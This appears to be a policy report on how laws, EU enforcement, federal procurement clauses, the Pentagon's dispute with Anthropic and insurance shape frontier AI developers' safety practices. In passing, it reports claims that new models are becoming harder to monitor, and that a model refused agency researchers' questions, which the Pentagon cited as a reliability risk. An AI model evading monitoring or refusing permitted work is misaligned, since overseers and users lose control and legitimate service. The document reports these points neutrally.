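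California passed two AI audit laws in September 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited. From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to register. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for independent verification organisations. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm.

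Lower expected legal costs could create some demand for audits without a mandate. For example, if a $2 million audit lowers a developer's expected legal costs by $3 million, it is worth buying. The size of the benefit is uncertain until courts decide how much weight to give an audit.

Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and set up an expert group to recommend stronger laws. It also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier developers and developing a kill switch that the government can verify, but both remain proposals.

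### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

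The Accord's promise of an external auditor goes beyond what California and New York require. But companies face no penalty for breaking that promise, so the Accord can raise a technique's value only through companies' concern for their reputation or fear that a law might replace the Accord. Meta signed the Accord but not the EU's Code, which is also voluntary but gives a regulator a detailed list of practices to ask about.

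### What have developers done differently?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the AI Act, so it must prove its compliance some other way.

Much of what the signatories agreed to was already normal. California's legislators acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety plans an industry practice, but complained that some developers reported too little or too inconsistently. ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* reports that Anthropic described the Illinois bill as formalising several measures that leading companies already followed. Outside evaluators were testing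 models for OpenAI and Anthropic before the Code existed.

The laws require little of these developers beyond what they already do. They should have more effect on companies that lag behind, and on leading companies that would otherwise abandon a practice when it became expensive. Neither effect is easy to see yet. For instance, it is hard to tell whether a developer kept an evaluation because the law made dropping it awkward or because it wanted to keep it.

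Some changes are easier to attribute to the rules. Signatories of the Code must give the AI Office their unredacted safety plans and a report on each new model. Large developers in California must regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. METR also published a safety plan template that follows the Code's structure and that anyone can copy. METR (2025) had based an earlier version on a draft of the Code, so the Code prompted some work before it was final.

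The Code could change how developers secure their models more than how they test them, since Wang and colleagues found little public evidence that companies were protecting model weights in 2024. But developers keep the details of their security secret, so outsiders may never learn whether the Code improved it.

The EU's duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them, which gives a rough idea of how well companies comply without the threat of a penalty. One duty was to publish a summary of the material used to train a model. When enforcement began, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined its informal talks on compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some may have had only older models, which have a later deadline. Even so, many companies hadn't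 published a summary, although doing so costs much less than most safety techniques.

### Enforcement so far

Those letters were part of the AI Office's first use of its new powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. A separate set of questions covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

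A company that gives the AI Office false or incomplete answers risks a fine. If the answers are not enough, the office can run its own evaluation of the model. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Code doesn't require interpretability-based audits, but questions like this could create some demand for them, because a developer with a working audit would have a better answer.

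The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules by early December 2026. In an open letter that Uuk describes, signatories were still urging the Commission in November to go beyond information requests, if necessary to fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results.

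In the US, California has taken a more forceful step by suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, but the lawsuit has not led to a penalty. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

### Is a 4 percent chance realistic?

The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented developer, with its turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. Its audit for hidden behaviour has an adoption gap of $60 million a year, so the audit pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the full fine by 4 percentage points:

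$60 million ÷ $1.5 billion = 0.04

That looks achievable, but it assumes the maximum fine. In July 2026 the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million (about $1 billion) under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. That is roughly 0.25 percent of the annual turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A fine at the same rate would cost the hypothetical developer $125 million.

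| Penalty | Fall in its yearly chance needed to close a $60 million gap |
|---|---|
| Full EU fine of $1.5 billion | 4 percentage points |
| Full EU fine, paid five years later | 6.4 percentage points |
| Half the maximum, $750 million | 8 percentage points |
| 0.25 percent of turnover, $125 million | 48 percentage points |
| One repeat violation in Illinois, $3 million | Impossible, since a certain fine covers only 5 percent of the gap |

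The second row assumes that the developer values money 10 percent less for each year it has to wait. Delays of this length are possible because the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and under a draft procedure each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The draft would raise the chance of a fine by making it harder for a developer to escape one by waiting, but a later fine also worries today's managers less.

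A developer might face a 10 percent chance of an EU fine for many reasons, but the hidden-behaviour audit would reduce that chance only for failures that it could have prevented or, in the AI Office's view, should have caught. Since the Code doesn't require the audit, leaving it out probably raises the chance of a fine by much less than 4 percentage points.

The figure is more plausible for duties that the Code spells out. The AI Office could establish a breach from the developer's own report if the developer released a powerful model with no outside evaluation and no exemption, or left model weights unencrypted with no alternative in place. After an accident, the chance of a large fine for either failure could well exceed 4 percent, though a fine of the full 3 percent of turnover would be surprising in a first case.

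Politics makes the estimate less certain. After the Google announcement, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned it of serious consequences. Most of the leading developers are American, so the Commission has to consider possible US retaliation against European industries unrelated to AI. Campaigners, meanwhile, have pressed it to act early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the campaigning groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

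Removal from the EU market could cost a developer more than a typical fine. If the invented developer had $10 billion in annual EU revenue and a 30 percent profit margin, a three-month ban would cost it $750 million in profit. As with the car emissions rule, the threat would be more credible against one developer than against all the leading ones at once.

State fines are too small to justify expensive techniques. At $3 million per repeat violation in Illinois, the hypothetical developer would need to avoid 20 repeat violations a year to justify the cost of its audit. The fines can still lead a company to write a plan or hire a compliance auditor, because those cost far less. A proven violation may also hurt the developer in a lawsuit or drive customers away, which could easily matter more than the fine.

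### Do early rules fix poor methods in place?

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two audit laws because national and international AI standards were still developing. It argued that the state would create its own system too early and add to a patchwork of conflicting rules, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. The association's members would have to pay for compliance, but the problem it describes is real. The Orange Book had the same problem when computer networks spread soon after its publication.

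Process requirements are easier to keep up to date. Under the Code, a developer must reassess its safety plan at least once a year, and sooner if an incident or a new capability makes the plan inadequate. It can use a different method if the results are as good or better. New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act, so the department can probably change many details without a new law. In California's yearly review, the state's technology department will recommend changes to the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers, but not to the safeguards.

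The Code is most precise about some of the oldest methods it lists, such as encryption and multi-factor authentication. These were standard in computer security long before frontier AI, so there is little risk that the EU has chosen them too soon. For newer techniques such as audits, the Code refers to the state of the art instead of naming a method. This avoids locking in a poor audit, but suppliers can't count on customers even if their audits are good.

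The Code's flexible wording may discourage developers from improving on current practice. It defines best practice as the methods that providers of the riskiest models currently accept as most effective, so an expensive audit that none of them accepts doesn't qualify. The state of the art is a separate and apparently higher standard, so the AI Office could insist on a method that works even if no developer uses it. But a developer that proved the audit worked would make it easier for the AI Office to demand it from everyone, including that developer. Carmakers had a similar reason not to succeed too early with cleaner exhausts. Independent researchers don't have that reason, and an outside group could raise the standard for every developer by publishing a reliable audit.

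## Can government purchasing conditions make developers adopt safeguards?

No US federal law requires frontier developers to use particular safeguards, but the major developers all sell to federal agencies and want to sell more. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that agencies can use this demand for contracts to impose requirements that no legislature has approved. Agencies impose these requirements through purchasing conditions, the terms they attach to a contract or to the competition for it. In 2026 federal agencies used such conditions to ask about safeguards and to demand fewer restrictions on how their staff could use AI.

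### From preference to requirement

Tillipman describes three ways a buyer's preference can become a requirement. The most formal is a statute in which Congress tells agencies to buy only products with a certain feature, as Section 508 did for accessible software. Passing a statute is slow, but the rule is public and a new president can't simply withdraw it. Congress has passed nothing similar for frontier AI.

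The executive branch can also act without Congress. The president signs an order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to apply it, and the agencies write it into their contracts. The federal rules on "unbiased AI" developed in this way:

1. The president signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".
2. OMB issued a memorandum setting out "Unbiased AI Principles".
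3. The Energy Department told its contracting officers to put a clause on these principles into AI contracts. It made compliance a condition of winning a contract and getting paid, and warned that it could end the contracts of companies that didn't comply.
4. The clause obliged contractors to pass the same terms to their subcontractors at every level.

These rules concern political bias, but the same steps could turn an order about dangerous-capability evaluations into a contract term.

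OMB has also issued general guidance on how agencies use and buy AI. One memorandum, M-25-21, requires impact assessments, and an agency may need information for these that only the supplier has. A draft contract clause published in March 2026 would have made suppliers hand over documents for these assessments, including any on their AI's known limitations. But it covered only documents that already existed, so a developer that had never tested for a danger would have had nothing to hand over about it.

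A 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, threatens companies with a heavier penalty. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This applies even to subcontractors. The threat could change what developers do, but it makes AI safer only if the policies require safeguards.

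Individual contracts are the least visible route. A contracting officer can give bidders credit for submitting a model to government testing, or consider the submission when judging whether a company can do the work. Neither requires a new law or regulation. Tillipman worries that outsiders will see only fragments of a system spread across thousands of contracts and will struggle to challenge it.

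### Passing or scoring higher

Tillipman calls a pass/fail condition a floor and a scoring advantage a discriminator. A discriminator can lead competing developers to adopt a safeguard that the agency doesn't require. Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and gives 10 points for an independent evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Without evaluations, one developer would score 85 and its rival 80. If the rival pays for an evaluation, its score rises to 90. The first developer then has to pay for one too, and wins with 95.

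Extra points work only when the competition is close. If the rival's score had been 60, an extra 10 points would not have won it the contract, and neither developer would have had a reason to pay for safeguards. A minimum requirement affects every bidder, but if an agency sets it too high, there may be no bidder that qualifies.

Someone has to judge whether a developer has met either kind of condition. Most agencies can't test a frontier model's hacking ability themselves, so they are likely to rely on a central tester. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help with evaluations for USAi, a platform on which federal agencies try out and adopt AI. Government testing of frontier models remains voluntary for developers under Executive Order 14409, though agencies may come to favour those that take part.

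### Developers without a government contract

Flow-down passes a contract's obligations from the main contractor to its suppliers. It matters in AI because agencies often buy a model inside another company's product. For example, a consulting firm might use a frontier developer's model to build a chatbot for a benefits agency. If the agency's contract requires notice when the model's safeguards weaken, the firm can give that notice only if the developer tells it. The firm therefore needs a matching promise from the developer, which may never have dealt with the agency.

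Contractors have a reason to seek such promises from suppliers even when no clause requires it. They certify to the government that they are meeting the contract's terms, and if a supplier's failure makes that certification false, they can face claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Tillipman expects contractors to pass on to suppliers duties such as reporting incidents and cooperating with audits.

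How well flow-down works probably depends on the contractor's bargaining power. A large cloud company can negotiate with a frontier developer, but a small firm that buys access on standard terms may have to accept them or choose another model. Flow-down also doesn't cover customers who do no government work, so a developer could offer the extra promises only to government contractors.

### The GSA clause

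The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from, so a clause in those contracts can reach many agencies at once. GSA published a draft AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in March 2026, revised it in June, and issued the final version on 28 September. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October for new invitations to bid, and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

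| Subject | March draft | June draft | In force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals based on the vendor's own policies | Forbidden | Term removed | Apparently still absent |
| Government testing | At any time, with the government's own tests | Kept | Kept |
| Suspending use of the AI | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Political neutrality | Vendor must make commercial efforts | Stricter, with a ban on adding partisan bias | Replaced by reasonable efforts to be accurate |
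| Foreign AI | Banned | Ban removed | Contractor must use US systems as far as possible |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |

The March draft's most disputed term was that AI systems "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the term targeted the controls around the model, such as filters, standing instructions and restrictions on use. It did not require vendors to retrain a model or change its weights.

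A misuse classifier is one of those controls. If a federal laboratory asked how a nerve agent works and the developer's classifier blocked the answer under company policy, the developer would have broken the contract. The draft would apparently have allowed the same refusal if it came from the model's training. It therefore discouraged a safeguard that a developer can adjust within hours, while allowing one that takes much longer to change.

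Baker Botts also saw a conflict between the draft's ban on refusals and its demand for truthful answers, because vendors often make a model refuse questions that it can't answer reliably. The draft allowed an agency and its contractor to agree to change the part that contained the ban, but a developer that wanted to keep its restrictions would have had to ask each time.

GSA dropped the ban in June, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that GSA also dropped a licence to use the AI for any lawful government purpose. PilieroMazza, another law firm, says the new licence covered only the purposes of the contract.

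Detailed accounts of the version now in force don't mention the ban returning (e.g. Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*; Mondaq, 2026, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*). The clause still overrides a vendor's commercial terms where they conflict. Without the ban, the clause contains less that a developer's usage policy could conflict with, though an agency can still ask for unrestricted use in a particular contract.

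Companies strongly influenced the final text. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the June draft, especially to its rules on unbiased AI and its possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA then removed most of the wording on bias and exempted some open-source models from the rules on foreign control. Contractors had similarly narrowed CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme. A clause that demanded expensive safeguards would probably meet at least as much resistance.

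### What the clause asks about safeguards

The clause requires a contractor to tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The same applies to changes that increase bias or make answers less accurate.

Suppose a developer's misuse classifier blocks 99 percent of dangerous test requests. An update meant to reduce false alarms lowers that to 95 percent, so five times as many of them get through. If the change counts as material, the contractor has to report it. The agency can then accept the change, ask for a stricter setting, run its own tests or stop using the model. The developer doesn't need permission for the update, and the notice can come after it.

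This is a process requirement that is fairly easy to meet. It sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer whose classifier has always been weak has nothing to report. It could create some demand for evaluations, because a developer has to measure its safeguards before and after an update to know whether they have weakened. But the March draft counted the seven days from when the contractor identified the change, and a rule worded like that may discourage developers from checking.

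Giving notice is also harder when the contractor doesn't control the model. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that a contractor remains responsible for a model it bought from another provider, but may depend on that provider to learn about changes and security incidents. If the consulting firm's developer takes ten days to announce a weaker classifier, the agency will hear about it late even if the firm passes the news on immediately.

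The government also has the right to test a model itself, using automated assessments of safety, bias, truthfulness and other factors it chooses. Under the March draft, it could run its own benchmarks on the system as set up for government users, and did not have to reveal the questions. Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from training its model to pass them. It also makes it hard for the developer to know in advance whether its model will pass, which was one of the problems with the Orange Book. The clause also does not appear to set a pass mark.

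These tests have commercial force because the government can suspend use of the model. The June draft allowed it to suspend use until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, while the final clause allows suspension at any time. This broadens the threat but may weaken the incentive to invest in safety. A developer will pay for a better safeguard if that protects its contract, but it can't count on that protection if the agency might suspend the model for an unrelated reason.

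GSA also requires suppliers to give the government ways to oversee, interrupt and trace what a model does. If a system works through several steps, a summary of its recorded steps must be available. MeriTalk notes that this doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, so it creates no demand for interpretability-based audits. The published accounts also don't mention any standard for protecting model weights. Most of the clause protects the government's data by controlling who can see it, where contractors store it and whether they can train models on it.

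That emphasis is understandable because an agency suffers much of the harm if a supplier leaks its files, but only a small part of the harm if a terrorist misuses the same model elsewhere. Contracting officers buy for their agency, so unless someone tells them to consider the wider public, they have some of the same incentives as a commercial customer.

The clause may not last in its present form. GSA issued it as a deviation from its usual regulations, so the agency can withdraw it or make it permanent through formal rulemaking. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved by the final version but worried about how it would work in practice.

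### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The March ban on refusals came just after a dispute over the same issue. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They later disagreed over military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

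When the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its contracts. He formally made the designation on 3 March 2026, four days after announcing it publicly, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The administration also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Baker Botts describes GSA's March draft as extending the Pentagon's demand to every AI vendor.

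The Pentagon's main argument was about reliability, because it feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence the Pentagon gave the court: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms of use.

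Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, went beyond the Pentagon's legal powers and violated the Constitution. It said the government was punishing the company for its public statements about AI. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had also resolved the earlier refusals, and the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery.

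Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so two courts heard the dispute. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the laws, which concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a national security system. The judge also found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and permanently blocked the designation.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority held that the person need not have hostile intentions, and that it was enough that Anthropic's training of Claude could limit military operations. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

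The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The appeals court found that the exclusion resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The court also found that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures before the exclusion, but that this did not change the outcome.

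On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, supported the request. They argued that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion before finding reasons for it. They also warned that companies could not keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

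A think tank aligned with President Trump supported the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

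### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide how the military uses an AI model, not about whether a safeguard worked. A vendor's restrictions limit what the agency buying the AI can do with it, so the agency has a reason to oppose them even when they might benefit the public. But the Pentagon's concern about reliability is also a safety concern, because soldiers could come to depend on a tool that stops working when they need it.

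Some safety techniques avoid this conflict. Protecting model weights and testing for dangerous capabilities don't restrict what an agency does with a model. The Pentagon also has good reasons to want strong protection for weights, since a foreign government that stole them could use the model against it. Purchasing conditions could therefore encourage these techniques while discouraging misuse classifiers and limits on use.

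When a government buyer dislikes a safeguard, the risk of losing contracts adds to the safeguard's cost. Suppose a strict classifier leaves the invented developer with an adoption gap of $60 million a year before counting government sales. If keeping the classifier also creates a 25 percent chance of losing $80 million a year in federal profit, the expected loss is $20 million a year and the gap grows to $80 million.

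The appeals court's ruling could make such losses more likely. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may be able to use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operations. Tillipman thinks other developers welcomed the government's later plans for voluntary testing partly because they had seen what happened to Anthropic.

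However, Anthropic kept its restrictions when it could have recovered its standing by dropping them. Tillipman says that contractors rarely walk away from the government and usually fight over the terms instead, and Anthropic's lawsuits fit that pattern. Its refusal to drop the restrictions shows that the government's leverage is limited, at least over a company that has made public promises about safety.

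### How much leverage does the government have?

The invented developer, with its turnover of $50 billion, might sell $200 million a year to federal agencies, or 0.4 percent of its sales. At a 40 percent profit margin, those sales earn it $80 million a year. A condition that required its audit for hidden behaviour would have to close a gap of $60 million:

$60 million ÷ $80 million = 0.75

The developer would buy the audit only if it cut the chance of exclusion by at least 75 percentage points. A strictly enforced pass/fail condition could do that, but a scoring advantage almost certainly couldn't. Raising the developer's chance of keeping the contracts by 10 percentage points would be worth $8 million, less than a seventh of the gap.

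The result depends heavily on how much the government buys:

| Yearly federal sales | Share of turnover | Profit at stake | Fall in the chance of exclusion needed to close a $60 million gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.2% | $40 million | Impossible, since even certain exclusion covers only two thirds of the gap |
| $200 million | 0.4% | $80 million | 75 percentage points |
| $500 million | 1% | $200 million | 30 percentage points |
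| $2.5 billion | 5% | $1 billion | 6 percentage points |

It is hard to say which row best matches a real developer. Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract is a useful clue, but that figure is the contract's total value rather than a year's sales, and it excludes other agencies. A better estimate would require accounts that separate a developer's sales to government from its other sales.

A developer can probably lose more than its direct sales to the government. In 2026 the Pentagon asked some contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove the products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, but some may drop a supplier early to avoid trouble. If exclusion also cost the hypothetical developer $300 million a year in sales to contractors, at the same margin, the profit at stake would rise from $80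 million to $200 million. The audit would then need to cut the chance of exclusion by only 30 percentage points.

The government also has less leverage over a developer that is short of computing power, because the developer could sell the capacity it had reserved for the government to other customers. If those sales replaced half the lost profit, exclusion would cost the developer $40 million, and no condition on direct federal sales would make the audit worth its cost.

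Purchasing conditions can much more easily get developers to adopt cheap safeguards than expensive ones. An outside evaluation with a net cost of $2 million breaks even for the developer if it cuts the chance of losing $80 million by just 2.5 percentage points. The seven-day notice is also easy to justify, because it costs little for a developer that already measures its safeguards. Government contracts of this size can get developers to test and report more, but they are unlikely to cover the cost of a safeguard that delays releases or drives away commercial customers.

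### A safety review before every contract

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, has proposed that AI models undergo safety reviews before their developers can win federal contracts. If developers had to pass the review, it would be a minimum requirement, and all of a developer's federal profit would depend on meeting it. Even then, the hypothetical developer would pay at most $80 million a year to pass.

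The government would also have to be willing to turn away a developer that failed. That is easy if another company sells a model that is nearly as good, but much harder if the developer has the best model for an urgent task. The former officials who supported Anthropic pointed out that, after excluding the company, the Pentagon was still interested in its Mythos model, which is unusually good at cybersecurity. An agency in that position may grant an exception, and once developers expect exceptions, the chance of exclusion falls well below 100 percent.

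A review would also need a standard. Most frontier developers would pass without changing anything if reviewers only checked that they had written a safety plan, but a developer might have to rebuild its security to pass a test of whether staff with inside access could steal the model weights.

If an agency reviews only the version of a system sold to the government, the developer could leave the commercial version unchanged. GSA's March draft had this weakness because its tests applied to the system as configured for government users. Reviewing the developer's whole safety programme would avoid the problem, but it would take longer and give agencies information about products they were not buying.

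### States and cities

State and local governments can also set conditions, but each buys much less than the federal government, so a single city's condition would rarely change how a frontier developer works. If 100 cities each spent $500,000 a year on the hypothetical developer's model, the developer would make $20 million on $50 million in sales, at a 40 percent margin. That could pay for several outside evaluations, but only if the cities set the same conditions.

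Cities have begun to coordinate how they buy AI. San José founded the GovAI Coalition, in which public agencies share model contract terms and a standard fact sheet that AI vendors fill in. Filling in one shared form takes a vendor less work than answering 100 different questionnaires, and the form lets a small city ask questions that its own staff might not have thought of. Cities still rely on the vendor's answers, since few could test a frontier model themselves.

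Federal terms could also apply to some state and local purchases. GSA's March draft covered any buyer that federal law allows to purchase through GSA, which includes state and local governments buying information technology. A state that wanted stronger safeguards could add its own conditions, but these might conflict with a federal agency's. If a state required a strict misuse classifier and the Pentagon refused to accept one, the developer might have to choose between them, and the Pentagon's contract would usually be worth more.

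## Will insurers require safety methods?

A government agency may object to a safeguard that limits what it can do with a model, but an insurer has little reason to. An insurer that covers a developer's accidents gains from almost anything that makes them rarer, because it has to pay for them. However, insurance creates moral hazard, since a developer that no longer bears the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one.

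### How insurance changes incentives

Insurers can make their customers more careful in several ways, and Trout collects examples from other industries:

- They charge careful customers less. One US study found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer.
- They refuse to sell a policy unless the customer takes certain precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, often insist on multi-factor authentication.
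- They send inspectors, as nuclear insurers do at power plants.
- They reject claims from customers who broke the policy's terms.
- They do safety research. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal regulator did.

Insurance can also weaken a developer's own incentive to use safety methods, a problem called moral hazard. Suppose a developer has a 4 percent chance each year of a $50 million loss. An audit that cuts the chance to 2 percent lowers its expected annual loss from $2 million to $1 million, so the audit is worth $1 million a year to the developer. If the developer then buys a policy that covers the whole loss for a fixed premium, the audit saves it nothing, and the insurer gets the benefit instead.

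The insurer can restore the incentive by cutting the premium by $1 million when the developer adopts the audit. It can also require the developer to pay the first part of any loss. If that part were $10 million, the audit would be worth $200,000 to the developer even with a fixed premium.

Perfect pricing only restores the level of care a developer would take without insurance. Insurance can make the developer safer than that only if something else was making it careless and the insurer can correct it.

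### Trout's two-step test

Trout bases his test for when insurance reduces harm on this idea. He works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), but the test can also give results unfavourable to insurance.

He first looks for reasons a company would take too little care without insurance, such as overconfidence or being unable to pay for the harm it causes. A startup with $5 billion in assets and a 1 percent yearly chance of a $20 billion court judgment can lose only the $5 billion, so it treats the risk as costing $50 million a year when it actually costs $200 million. An insurer covering the full judgment would have to charge at least $200 million a year.

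Since customers already punish everyday errors, Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders.

The second question is whether the insurer will work hard enough to overcome the moral hazard its own policy creates. Trout expects more effort from an insurer that has a few large customers, because the cost of inspecting each one is small compared with what the insurer could lose. People in the industry told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Specialist insurers also tend to do better, as do mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders).

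Competition can discourage insurers from funding research that makes a developer safer, because a rival that didn't pay for the research can then offer that developer a cheaper policy. Insurers also struggle when criminals cause the losses, when the law or technology changes quickly, and when harm appears decades later, as it did with asbestos.

Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance for small, frequent pollution seems to have made companies more careless in some cases and only slightly more careful in others, but insurance for disasters such as leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. Trout acknowledges that his model needs more testing against evidence.

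### Boilers and nuclear plants

Steam boilers are the classic example of insurers improving safety. Boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. Its engineers knew what to look for, such as corrosion and faulty valves, and an inspection cost far less than an explosion. Boilers became safer, though better steel and state safety codes also helped. Owners also had a strong interest in safety, since an explosion could destroy their factory.

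Nuclear power is a closer comparison to frontier AI because an accident could harm many outsiders and insurers at first had almost no claims to learn from. US electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because nobody would sell them affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, set out who was liable for an accident, capped the liability, and provided government support for losses above what insurers would cover.

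Insurers responded by pooling their money in an organisation now called American Nuclear Insurers. It has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff, inspects the plants it covers and charges higher premiums for those that do badly. Its ratings agree fairly well with the federal regulator's reports and with the private scores of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body.

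The insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The government's latest estimate at the time was once every 20,000 years. In 1992, researchers compared both figures with actual events and found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) gives an example of how much power private inspectors can have. After a plant operator ignored warnings, a private inspection institute shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

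The nuclear case is good evidence that insurers can assess the risk of a rare catastrophe, but weaker evidence that they made plants safer, because federal inspectors were visiting the same plants and could shut them down. The insurers' exposure was also limited. The most that American Nuclear Insurers will pay has hardly risen since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the Act's cap limits what the industry pays for an accident without limiting the damage.

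Insurers have done much worse with dangers they hadn't thought about. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Trout concludes that insurers can price a risk they know about even when they are unsure of its size. Frontier AI probably poses some known risks of uncertain size and some risks that nobody has identified.

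### Did cyber insurance improve security?

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the market for cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which protections worked, then offer discounts to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), academics who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that the market grew but did little to improve security.

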